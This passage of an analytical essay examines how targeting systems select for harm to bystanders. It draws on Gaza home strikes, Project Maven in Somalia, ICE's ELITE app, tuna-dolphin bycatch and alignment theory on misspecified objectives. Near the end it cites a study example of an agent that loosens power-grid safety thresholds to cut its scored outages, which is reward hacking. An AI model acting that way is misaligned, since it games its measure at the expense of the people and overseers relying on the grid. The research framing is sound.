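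Two later sources give better figures for the number of dead, but neither links individual deaths to the reason for a strike. Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza and estimated, in results released in 2025, that about 75,000 people had died violently up to early January 2025. About 56% of the dead were women, children or people over 64. Those groups make up roughly three quarters of Gaza's population, so men of working age were heavily overrepresented among the dead but were still a minority of them. Strikes on men at home with their families would produce that pattern, but so would ground fighting combined with heavy bombing. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths in all. This suggests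 that about one in six of the dead was a fighter whom the army could name.

The explanations do predict different things, and records of individual strikes could separate them.

| If this were the main cause | Strike records should show |
|---|---|
| Selection by ease of location | Houses make up a larger share of the strikes than of the occasions when the army could have struck the same men |
| Error | Most of the civilian deaths occur where the listed man was a civilian or was not there |
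| Munitions | With equally full houses, far fewer people die when the bomb is small and precise |
| Permissive rules alone | The places struck are about as crowded as the places where the army could have struck but did not |
| Revenge | Of two equally easy occasions, officers tend to take the one with more people present |

Two of these predictions depend on the occasions when the IDF could have attacked but didn't, and no public source records them. An investigator would need to know when the IDF located each listed man and who was with him, whether or not it attacked. Casualty monitors can't reconstruct this because they see only the strikes that happened. The IDF might be able to, if it kept the tracking data.

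By the spring of 2024 most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced, which the sources said had impaired the automated search for houses. If the army had chosen homes for convenience, strikes on junior men among their families should then have become less frequent even if the rules hadn't changed. The sources do say that the army had stopped mass-producing targets of this kind, but they also mention American pressure and the wish to save bombs, so the change can't be attributed to any one cause.

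### Houses in Pakistan

An army can select for family homes without AI. In earlier Israeli wars, officers worked out by hand where a senior commander lived and when he was at home, so that he could be struck there. The work was slow, and the list held only a few dozen names. Software matters here mainly because it removed that limit.

CIA drone strikes in Pakistan had followed a similar pattern. In 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, analysed ten years of strikes in the country's tribal areas and found that about three in five had hit domestic buildings, more than any other kind of target. Attacks on houses were twice as likely at night as in the afternoon, and those in the evening, when families gather, were particularly deadly. The Bureau contrasted this with Afghanistan, where rules meant to protect civilians had banned strikes on buildings except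 in the most urgent situations.

The figure of three in five needs to be compared with how much time the targets spent at home, because an attacker who struck at random moments would hit a man at home 60% of the time if he spent 60% of his hours there. Some of the houses may also have been meeting places or lodgings for fighters, which would give the CIA a military reason to attack them. The difference between night and afternoon is stronger evidence of selection, although people are also at home more at night. The Pakistani data do show that strikes can concentrate on homes, at the hours when homes are full, without a system like "Where's Daddy?".

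### Project Maven in Somalia

If software makes targets easier to find, civilian harm might rise simply because there are more strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), published by Airwars with The Intercept, makes a plain before-and-after comparison of US operations in Somalia. It covers two years on each side of December 2017, when Project Maven reportedly reached an airbase there. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and similar data.

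Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 before Maven to 153 afterwards, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. With so few strikes, the change from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

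The study also can't show that AI caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now! that this lifted the requirement of near certainty before a strike, and experts told The Intercept (2019) that looser standards could be one reason for civilian deaths. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks, and the military made more use of private contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes time under both sets of rules, unlike the "after" period, which falls entirely under the new ones. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would be fairer, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

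The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived tally, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, while the US military had confirmed five. The study's minimum of 104 deaths for four years is higher than Airwars' low estimate for the whole campaign, so the two counts apparently use different standards of evidence.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they provide little evidence about selection because they don't show where the targets were or whether the attackers could have reached them somewhere emptier. Shabibi describes only one strike in detail, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria.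 Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the attackers mistook civilians for a target.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest recent case also looks like an error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

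The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the coding it passed to the command in charge of the war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

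The fullest findings are in a Pentagon report that officials were still withholding in mid-October. According to Crust News, Bloomberg wrote that the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

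On this evidence, the strike was an error in the sense used here, because the children's presence was not a reason the building was on the target list. The building would still have been a target if the school had moved elsewhere, but presumably not if someone had corrected the database. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the strikes hit families even when the data were correct.

Calling the strike an error doesn't excuse anyone. CNN, in a story that KEYT carried, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the target data were badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. They chose to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed. The rush may also have selected for harm to civilians. If it favoured targets that were ready to use, it may have favoured old entries over ones still under review, and an old entry is more likely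 to describe a building that civilians have since moved into. Anyone with access to the full target list could check this by comparing the ages of the entries that the military struck with those of the entries it left alone.

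## Two civilian cases: immigration arrests and tuna fishing

By October 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were using an app called ELITE to look for people to deport. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, uses an internal user guide to describe the app. The guide doesn't name the developer, but a contract addendum with the software company Palantir lists a tool with the same full name, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement.

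ELITE shows officers possible targets on a map, which they can filter by criteria such as location or criminality. Officers can select people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to see everyone listed inside it. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photo, date of birth and address. The address has a confidence score out of 100, which depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The guide gives 98.95 and 77.25 as example scores. Some addresses come from the US health department.

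The score rates an address without accounting for the time of day, so it is not the chance of finding a man at home at 3 a.m. ICE has not published how often an address that scores 77 is correct. An officer identified in court records as JB, whose unit looks for fugitives, testified that the app "gives you a probability" but never certainty.

Drawing a shape matters more for bystanders than the score does, because the officer is then choosing between areas instead of people. JB said under oath in December 2025 that "you're going to go to a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% likelihood that the person lives there.

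If the scores are roughly probabilities, an officer can estimate how many listed people live in an area by adding up the scores. The doubtful house adds 0.1 of a person. An apartment complex with 30 pins at 50% each should contain about 15 of the listed people, while a house with one pin at 98.95 contains at most one. A team that wants several arrests from one trip will prefer the complex, although its records are much worse. About 15 of its pins will be wrong, and somebody else probably lives at most of those addresses.

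### The arrests in Woodburn

JB was testifying about an operation on 30 October 2025 in Woodburn, a farming town in Oregon. Officers in three unmarked SUVs waited outside an apartment complex. They later broke the window of a van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. Her lawyers say officers arrested more than 30 other people in the same "dragnet".

Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* uses the judge's opinion to trace the steps. The team went to the complex on "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. In a group chat, one officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an "immigration nexus". Officers read number plates at random to a colleague, who looked them up. When a man got into a white van, they found that its registered owner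 was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving. An officer then ran M-J-M-A-'s photograph through a facial recognition app, which returned a "similar person". A second search returned someone else. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

An immigration nexus could be any past dealing with the immigration authorities, so lawful immigrants who had since become citizens could have one. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Some of the pins that make an area look dense may therefore mark people ICE has no power to deport.

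It's less clear how much ELITE influenced the choice of Woodburn. JB suggested that officers had used it to generate leads, but he explained the term "target rich" by referring to the number plates. Kasubhai found that officers picked Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there, which they could have known without an app. The testimony is good evidence of how an officer reasons from the map, but weaker evidence that the map led officers to this complex. *From Records to Raids*, by the lawyers Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), notes that the public record still lacks basic facts about the app's accuracy and its role in arrests, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes the app as a source of "normalized address data".

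Kasubhai ruled in February 2026 that ICE's practice in Oregon was probably unlawful. He barred officers there from making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they first have probable cause to believe the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the government appealed in April.

### Arrests that ICE labelled collateral

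Since August 2025, ICE has labelled arrests as "targeted" or "collateral", which gives some idea of how often its officers arrest people they had not set out to find. The Deportation Data Project, a research group that obtains ICE's records through freedom of information requests, published the labels in March 2026, and several organisations have counted them.

| Place and period | Arrests | Share labelled collateral |
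|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Operation Midway Blitz, autumn 2025 | about 4,000 | 53% |
| Minnesota, September to November 2025 | 528 | about 19% |
| Minnesota, Operation Metro Surge, from December 2025 | 3,785 | about 35% |
| United States, August 2025 to early March 2026 | about 253,000 | about 25% |

The Chicago figure comes from CPOST, a University of Chicago research centre. Its *Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) adds that 82% of the arrests took place in the community rather than in jails and similar places where the person was already in custody. It also describes collateral arrests as close to zero before and after the operation. The claim about the period before is doubtful, because the labels had existed for only a few weeks when the operation began in September.

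In *ICE labeled 1,300 arrests during Operation Metro Surge as ‘collateral’*, Chen (2026) matched some of the Minnesota records to court files. In one case, agents followed a car into an elementary school parking lot and said they were looking for someone named Helen. They detained three of the passengers, none of whom was Helen.

Stateline (2026) counted about 64,000 collateral arrests nationwide. More than half of the arrests in the District of Columbia were collateral, as were 41% of those in Illinois and at least 30% in eight other states. Of the people taken in collateral arrests, 18% had a criminal conviction of any kind, compared with 33% of people taken in other arrests. A lawsuit in Idaho concerns an extreme case, in which agents with warrants for five people arrested 105 immigrants at a Latino community event.

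The labels are not very reliable. ICE didn't answer Chen's request for a definition. During the Minnesota surge, agents chased a Venezuelan man, Alfredo Aljorna, because they mistook him for someone else, but the record that matches his arrest is marked "targeted". ICE also says the Deportation Data Project's data are inaccurate, although the agency supplied them and has published no alternative.

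### Whether these people are bystanders

The government argues that people arrested in this way are deportable too. Tom Homan, the White House's border adviser, has said repeatedly since early 2025 that officers looking for one person will also arrest anyone else they find who is in the country illegally. On this view, an officer who leaves a deportable neighbour alone is failing to enforce the law.

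Whether the three passengers' arrests are a side effect depends partly on the objective. If the task is to find Helen, the passengers are bystanders and their arrests are a side effect. If the task is to make eight arrests a day, each passenger's arrest counts toward the goal and is not a side effect. According to the officers in the Gaza case, a suspect's family added nothing to the army's tally of targets. ICE's arrest goals, by contrast, can give a team a reason to go where other people are, if those people are deportable.

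Officers also need more than evidence that someone is deportable to arrest him on the spot. Federal law allows an arrest without a warrant only if they have reason to believe both that he is in the country unlawfully and that he is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. In January 2026, ICE told its officers to document their judgment about the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest, and government lawyers argued that this settled the matter in Oregon. Kasubhai suggested that the instruction didn't match how officers had actually been making arrests.

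Citizens and lawful residents are bystanders under either objective. In North Carolina, four citizens and a visa holder have sued over their arrests during a November 2025 crackdown. One said agents pushed him to the ground and handcuffed him while he was landscaping. The collateral figures can't show how common such arrests are, because the data leave out arrests of US citizens.

### Quotas and policy as rival explanations

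None of these figures isolates the effect of ELITE, because they cover whom ICE arrested but not whether anyone used the app to choose where to make the arrests. The agency also changed several other things around the same time.

Arrest quotas came earlier. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas* cites a January 2025 Washington Post report that each field office had orders to make 75 arrests a day. Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, later gave the national target as 3,000 a day. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh, an analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, told Stateline that targeted arrests require investigation, which "just would not yield the kind of numbers ICE was being told to produce". A team under that pressure would look for crowded places even without a map.

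Policy also changed. The previous administration often declined to take custody of people outside its enforcement priorities, such as those with no serious conviction. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) reports that the new administration dropped these priorities, and that arrests outside jails and prisons were eleven times as frequent in January 2026 as in the last six months of the previous administration. The large city operations began in Los Angeles in June 2025, some months before the first public evidence of ELITE in the field.

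The number of collateral arrests also depends on the scale of an operation. The government had sent 3,000 federal agents to Minnesota. If collateral arrests there had stayed at 19% of the total, the surge would still have produced about 720 of them. The higher share accounts for the other 580 or so. If Minnesota's officers already had the app in the autumn, its presence can't explain why the share rose in December.

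ELITE may still have made a difference by making crowded areas quicker to find and easier to justify to a supervisor. To measure this effect, a researcher would need to compare teams with and without the map that had the same arrest goal and legal instructions, and would need a record of the areas each team passed over. ICE has published neither the data for that comparison nor such a record.

### Finding tuna by finding dolphins

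Tuna fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific has a much longer record. In these waters, which stretch from Mexico to Peru, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath herds of spotted and spinner dolphins. Biologists think this gives the tuna some protection from predators. Dolphins surface to breathe, and seabirds often gather above them, so a lookout with binoculars or in a helicopter can spot a herd from miles away, though the tuna below are invisible.

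Crews began to exploit this on a large scale in the late 1950s, when they switched from poles to purse seines, long nets that close at the bottom like a drawstring bag. Speedboats chase the dolphins and herd them together. The tuna stay underneath, and the ship lays its net around both. Fishers call each use of the net a "set".

The dolphins therefore show where the tuna are and hold them in place during the chase. Nobody on board wanted the dolphins dead, but many became tangled or trapped under folds of the net and drowned.

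Wade (1995), in *Revised Estimates of Incidental Kill of Dolphins*, estimated that tuna fishing killed 4.9 million dolphins from 1959 to 1972, an average of about 350,000 a year. Few trips in that period carried a scientific observer, so the figure is much less certain than later counts.

| Year | Dolphins killed |
|---|---|
| 1959–1972, yearly average | about 350,000 |
| 1986 | about 133,000 |
| 1992 | about 15,500 |
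| 1993 | about 3,600 |
| 1998 | about 1,900 |

The count of dolphin deaths was below 1,000 in most years of the 2010s. Crews still made roughly 10,000 sets on dolphins in 1998, about as many as in the mid-1980s, so nearly all of the long-term fall came from killing fewer dolphins in each set.

### How crews stopped killing most of them

The main technique is *backing down*. Once the net has closed, the crew hauls part of it aboard and the captain puts the ship into reverse. The drag stretches the rest of the net into a long channel and pulls the floats at its far end under water. The dolphins, near the surface, slip out over the sunken edge, while the tuna tend to stay deeper and closer to the ship. If the tuna head for the opening, the captain slows down and the floats rise again. Crew members in rafts help any remaining dolphins out of the net. In the early 1970s a captain named Harold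 Medina added a panel of finer mesh at the far end, where dolphins had been catching their snouts and flippers.

This works because the crew needs the dolphins only until the net closes. Releasing them afterwards takes some time and may let a few fish escape. When bystanders are the cue for choosing a target, protecting them after the choice may be easier than changing how targets are ranked.

But captains had invented backing down by about 1960, and dolphins kept dying in enormous numbers for another decade. Some captains were much better at backing down than others, and those who did it badly caught just as much tuna.

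The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 gave the US government the power to regulate the killing of dolphins. The government put observers on American boats and set a limit for the whole US fleet, which fell to 20,500 dolphins a year by 1981. American boats killed far fewer dolphins than before, but other countries' fleets were growing and the law did not limit them in the same way. That is largely why the total still reached 133,000 in 1986.

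A fleet-wide limit also has a weakness, because if one careless captain uses up much of the allowance, all the others may have to stop. Under the La Jolla Agreement of 1992, the fishing countries instead gave each large vessel its own yearly *dolphin mortality limit*. A captain who reached it had to stop setting on dolphins until the next year, whatever the rest of the fleet had done. Every large vessel had to carry an observer, who counted the dead dolphins. A treaty that took effect in 1999 made the system binding and capped total dolphin deaths at 5,000 a year.

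Dolphin deaths fell by about three quarters between 1992 and 1993, the first year of the vessel limits. The number of dolphin sets fell by about a third, which alone would have cut deaths to about 10,400. Deaths fell to 3,600, so crews must also have become more careful, or the worst crews must have stopped. The limits can't explain the earlier decline from 133,000 to 15,500. Wider observer coverage, training for captains and pressure from tuna buyers probably account for much of that.

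### What the fleets caught instead

Pressure from buyers grew after an activist, Samuel LaBudde, took a job on a Panamanian tuna boat and secretly filmed dolphins dying in its nets. In 1990 the three largest American canners announced that they would no longer buy tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. Many US boats left for the western Pacific. Others stayed in the eastern Pacific and looked for tuna under floating objects, at first mostly logs and later rafts that the crews built and fitted with radio buoys.

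Floating objects also attract tuna, but mostly small ones, along with many other species. Observer data from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages the fishery, led to an often-reprinted comparison of the unintended catch for 10,000 sets of each kind in the 1990s.

| Animals | Sets on dolphins | Sets on floating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 4,000 | 25 |
| Small tuna | 70,000 | 130 million |
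| Mahi-mahi | 100 | 514,000 |
| Billfish | 520 | 6,500 |
| Sea turtles | 100 | 1,000 |

The sets on floating objects also caught about 140,000 sharks, far more than the sets on dolphins. On these numbers, moving from dolphins to floating objects spared about 4,000 dolphins and caught roughly 130 mahi-mahi and 35 sharks for each dolphin spared. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of set don't bring in the same amount of saleable tuna. The species also differ in how well they can bear the losses, since mahi-mahi breed quickly and many sharks and turtles take years to mature.

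Bigeye tuna also suffered. Purse seiners in the eastern Pacific caught fewer than 10,000 tonnes of bigeye in 1993 and about 60,000 in 1996, as crews began to use drifting rafts farther offshore. Many of these fish were too young to have bred.

*An Ecological View of the Tuna–Dolphin Problem* (Hall, 1998) used data of this kind to argue that avoiding dolphins altogether could do more ecological damage than carefully setting nets around them. Hall worked for the IATTC, which had an interest in keeping the fishery open, but the counts support the claim that the harm moved to other species. People who care about each dolphin as an individual, or who give dolphins more moral weight than fish, can accept the counts and still prefer fishing around floating objects. Buyers can't learn about this choice from a label that promises only "dolphin-safe" tuna.

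Immigration enforcement may have shifted in a similar way. Stateline found that collateral arrests fell after December 2025, when outrage over the city sweeps was growing. Villagran (2026), in *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights*, reports that by September 2026 ICE, wary of bad publicity, had turned to local police to help raise its arrest numbers. A fall in the harm people are watching may therefore be a poor guide to total harm.

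### Mapping catch and bycatch together

Including several species in the ranking is one way to avoid moving the harm from one to another. EcoCast, a tool developed for the swordfish fishery off California, does this with a daily map. The boats there used drift gillnets, long nets that hang in the water overnight and also catch leatherback turtles, blue sharks and California sea lions as *bycatch*, or unintended catch.

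Hazen and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *A Dynamic Ocean Management Tool to Reduce Bycatch and Support Sustainable Fisheries*. They used satellite tags and observers' records, which show where each species has been, to build models that predict where it is likely to be today, given conditions such as water temperature. EcoCast then adds the prediction for swordfish and subtracts those for the other species, each weighted to reflect how much managers worry about it.

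Suppose one patch of sea scores 0.8 for swordfish and 0.6 for leatherback turtles, and another scores 0.7 and 0.1. A captain who looks only at swordfish picks the first patch. If managers subtract half the turtle score from the swordfish score, the first patch gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The captain then picks the second patch, which gives up a little swordfish and avoids most of the turtles.

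Hazen and colleagues compared the maps with the existing rules, which close a large fixed area for part of every year. They found that closures that moved with the animals could be two to ten times smaller and still protect the endangered species adequately. Pons and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Trade-offs between Bycatch and Target Catches in Static versus Dynamic Fishery Closures*, using past data from 15 fisheries around the world. Fixed closures would have cut bycatch by 16% on average, and moving closures by 57%, without reducing the catch of the target species.

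Both results come from models and past records, so they don't show what happens when captains respond to the map, for instance by crowding into the patches it recommends. EcoCast may never get a full trial in the fishery it was built for, because a 2022 law is phasing out these nets.

The method also depends on swordfish and turtles being most likely to be found in different places. Ocean conditions are a common cause of where both animals go, but the two don't prefer exactly the same conditions. A map of yellowfin and dolphins would be much less useful, since the best places to find one are also the best places to find the other.

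In this respect the immigration case is closer to the swordfish case than to the tuna case. People whom ICE could deport live beside citizens and lawful residents because they share employers, rents, languages and often families. Officers could separate them by investigating and arresting one person at a time, although that takes longer and leads to fewer arrests. The case fits the common-cause pattern only partly, because ELITE's map can also show people who are in the country lawfully. Their pins make an area look denser, which serves as a cue to officers looking for somebody else.

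### Why dolphin deaths were easier to count

A dead dolphin in a net is easy to identify, and the observer who records it doesn't work for the captain. The observer also records sets in which no dolphin dies, so managers can calculate a death rate and compare captains. Captains can reduce the number of deaths, and one who kills too many dolphins loses access to the best fishing for the rest of the year. Backing down, the remedy, cost little because the crew kept the tuna.

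ICE's officers have no independent observer beside them. The agency decides which arrests are collateral, and the public has those labels only because researchers went to court for the records. Arrest data can't include people whom officers stopped and let go, or areas they chose not to visit. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. The closest equivalent to an observer's log is in Oregon, where Kasubhai ordered the government to report every thirty days on any warrantless arrests there and their circumstances. Those reports could reveal unlawful arrests, but a lawful collateral arrest would still count towards a daily goal.

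Even the dolphin count misses some of the harm. Gerrodette and Forcada (2005), in *Non-recovery of Two Spotted and Spinner Dolphin Populations in the Eastern Tropical Pacific Ocean*, found that two of the worst-hit populations had not clearly recovered by 2000, years after recorded deaths had fallen to low levels. One possible reason is that calves lose their mothers during the chase. Biologists found fewer dead calves in the nets than they expected from the number of nursing mothers killed. Observers can't see a calf that is left behind and dies miles from the ship, so its death doesn't count towards the vessel's limit.

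## Why a system does not register the harm

The deaths of orphaned dolphin calves are missing from the feedback, the information a system receives after it acts. A harm can also be missing from the score, or from the data describing the situation before the system acts. *Side-effect blindness* is a system's failure to register a harm for any of these reasons.

### Missing from the score, the data or the feedback

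When police software ranks addresses by the chance of finding a suspect, children living at an address do not affect its ranking, even if the software's files list them. The home alerts that Israeli officers described also did not take families into account, although the officers knew about them.

Missing data can hide a harm that the score would have counted. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, studied the eleven-day war in Gaza in May 2021. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) praises the Israeli army's use of AI to find targets, but notes that the army had no data to train its algorithms on "what is not a target" because nobody had kept records of the possible targets its analysts had examined and rejected. The passage doesn't name the software, but Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel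 is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, connects the finding to the Gospel, a system that recommends targets such as rocket launchers and command posts to a human analyst. JINSA's vice president, Blaise Misztal, said he hoped the army had fixed the problem since 2021.

Suppose nine out of ten known command posts have a large aerial on the roof. Software trained only on command posts will treat an aerial as a strong sign of one. It cannot learn from those examples that 300 ordinary buildings in the same district also have aerials, so a building with an aerial is far more likely to be an ordinary building than a command post. Records of the buildings that analysts had ruled out would have provided some of that information.

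The lack of data on non-targets mainly causes the software to flag the wrong targets. Better data on non-targets might save people in a wrongly flagged building, but it would not protect the family of a man the software had correctly identified. Protecting them would require data on who lives with him.

A gap in the feedback, such as the English police forces' lack of data on children at arrests, makes the other gaps harder to notice. If a force records only whether it caught the suspect, it will count a raid that did so as a success even if the house was full of children. Software trained on those records would learn to recommend more such raids.

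Filling one gap doesn't fill the others. A score that subtracts points for each child has no effect if the data don't record children. If the police add data on where children sleep but the score still counts only arrests, the software may use the children's location to find their father.

### What happens to the variables an objective omits

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a reason to expect a harm that is merely missing from the score to be worse than chance would produce. He considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a serious problem if people care about one of them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

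The word *often* in Russell's claim matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that the claim is not obviously true in every case. It is likely to hold when a system pushes some quantity to a level that would never occur naturally, but perhaps not when the quantity only has to reach a plausible value. An omitted variable must also have some connection to the score, or optimisation will not favour moving it in either direction.

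*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about one such connection. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. The human can describe only J of these attributes to a robot, where J is less than L. The robot's score rises with each of the J attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. A state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) is 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

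The robot raises its score as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise an attribute that is in the score, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Such a state need not be terrible, but their main theorem gives a condition under which it will be. For every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing any incomplete score will eventually take the human below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, so if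 it fails, some incomplete score avoids this outcome.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and well-being each start at about 6.8, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then about 17.6. The system scores only revenue and engagement, and it raises both equally at the expense of the other two. Utility first rises to 20, when all four values equal 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement each reach 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1. If diversity and well-being could fall below zero, utility could drop further.

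The result depends on the shared budget, because the robot gains from lowering diversity only if doing so frees resources. The model applies to the officers posted around a suspect's house, who can't answer emergency calls elsewhere, but not to the children asleep inside, because frightening them frees no resources.

Correlated harm can arise without a shared budget, as long as people tend to be present in the options that score highest. The choice between the home and the empty work yard could also be described as a budget, since the yard has fewer bystanders and a lower chance of success, but that description works only where sparing people lowers the score. Waiting for a night when the family is away doesn't lower the score, but software that ignores bystanders doesn't rate that night any higher either. Families are at home most nights, so an arbitrary choice among equally good nights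 will usually fall on one when they are there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can do better by giving the robot a new score at regular intervals. Their guarantee requires that the robot waste no resources and change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and that the human see the whole state of the world each time. A human who couldn't measure well-being wouldn't know it had fallen, and so would have no reason to change the score.

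The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarizes the referees' views for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, described the results as interesting but noted a concern about whether they apply to current real-world settings. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection, by Neth, that the model covers only scores that leave attributes out entirely. A score might respond to everything people care about, but in a simplified way.

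Cross and colleagues find that scores that are wrong for only a few states can also be catastrophic. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. The agent values three settings just as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The example doesn't show how often training would produce such a score.

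### A theorem about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a shared budget. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This makes outages rarer but a catastrophic blackout more likely.

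One way to define catastrophe is to compare two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about the world or what people want, so it achieves little and does little damage. The second is very capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of what people value. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two agents.

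Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a score must contain to keep a fully capable agent above that threshold. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. The designer needs more than one because any single outcome may turn out to be unattainable. They suggest the total could be millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent. But another of their theorems shows that with weaker optimization pressure, even a score that contains little information can be enough for an agent to do better than one that knows nothing.

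In their model, as in the search for a suspect, the danger comes from competence, but the mechanism is different. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another or, in an extended version, that the value of one group of similar outcomes gives no information about the value of another group. The agent then ends in a bad outcome because most outcomes are bad and the score contains too little information to pick out the good ones. The police, by contrast, have harmless options such as the work yard, but their score steers them away from these.

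Limiting the agent's capabilities, one of the proposed remedies, would also help less here. Even a weak search can produce much of the harm from selection, so a limit that prevents a catastrophe could leave that harm in place. The theorem doesn't establish what happens with systems that stop learning before deployment, since these may not be pursuing a fixed objective.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), distinguishes catastrophic performance from performance that is merely detrimental, or worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental, and by this standard most correlated harm would probably be merely detrimental too. The paper also distinguishes harm caused as a by-product from harm caused by malice. People who cut down a rainforest kill its animals without meaning to, which Marklund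 and colleagues consider arguably much better for the animals than deliberate torture.

### Means, cue or by-product

The loggers would cut down the same trees if the forest had no animals in it. We can ask of any system that harms bystanders whether it would choose differently if they were absent and everything else stayed the same.

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to analyse such questions with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that include the system's decision and its score and use arrows to show what affects what. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes variables that a system has an incentive to control from those it has an incentive to respond to. A system has an incentive to control a variable when it can raise its score by influencing that variable, which means a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable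 to the score. It has an incentive to respond to a variable when the best decision depends on that variable.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that a system should be said to have an incentive to control only things it can influence. Police might catch more suspects if it were always 3 a.m., but they have no incentive to control the time because they can't influence it. The arrows in a diagram must also represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that fit the same statistics whatever the system does, but only one diagram in each pair shows the right incentives.

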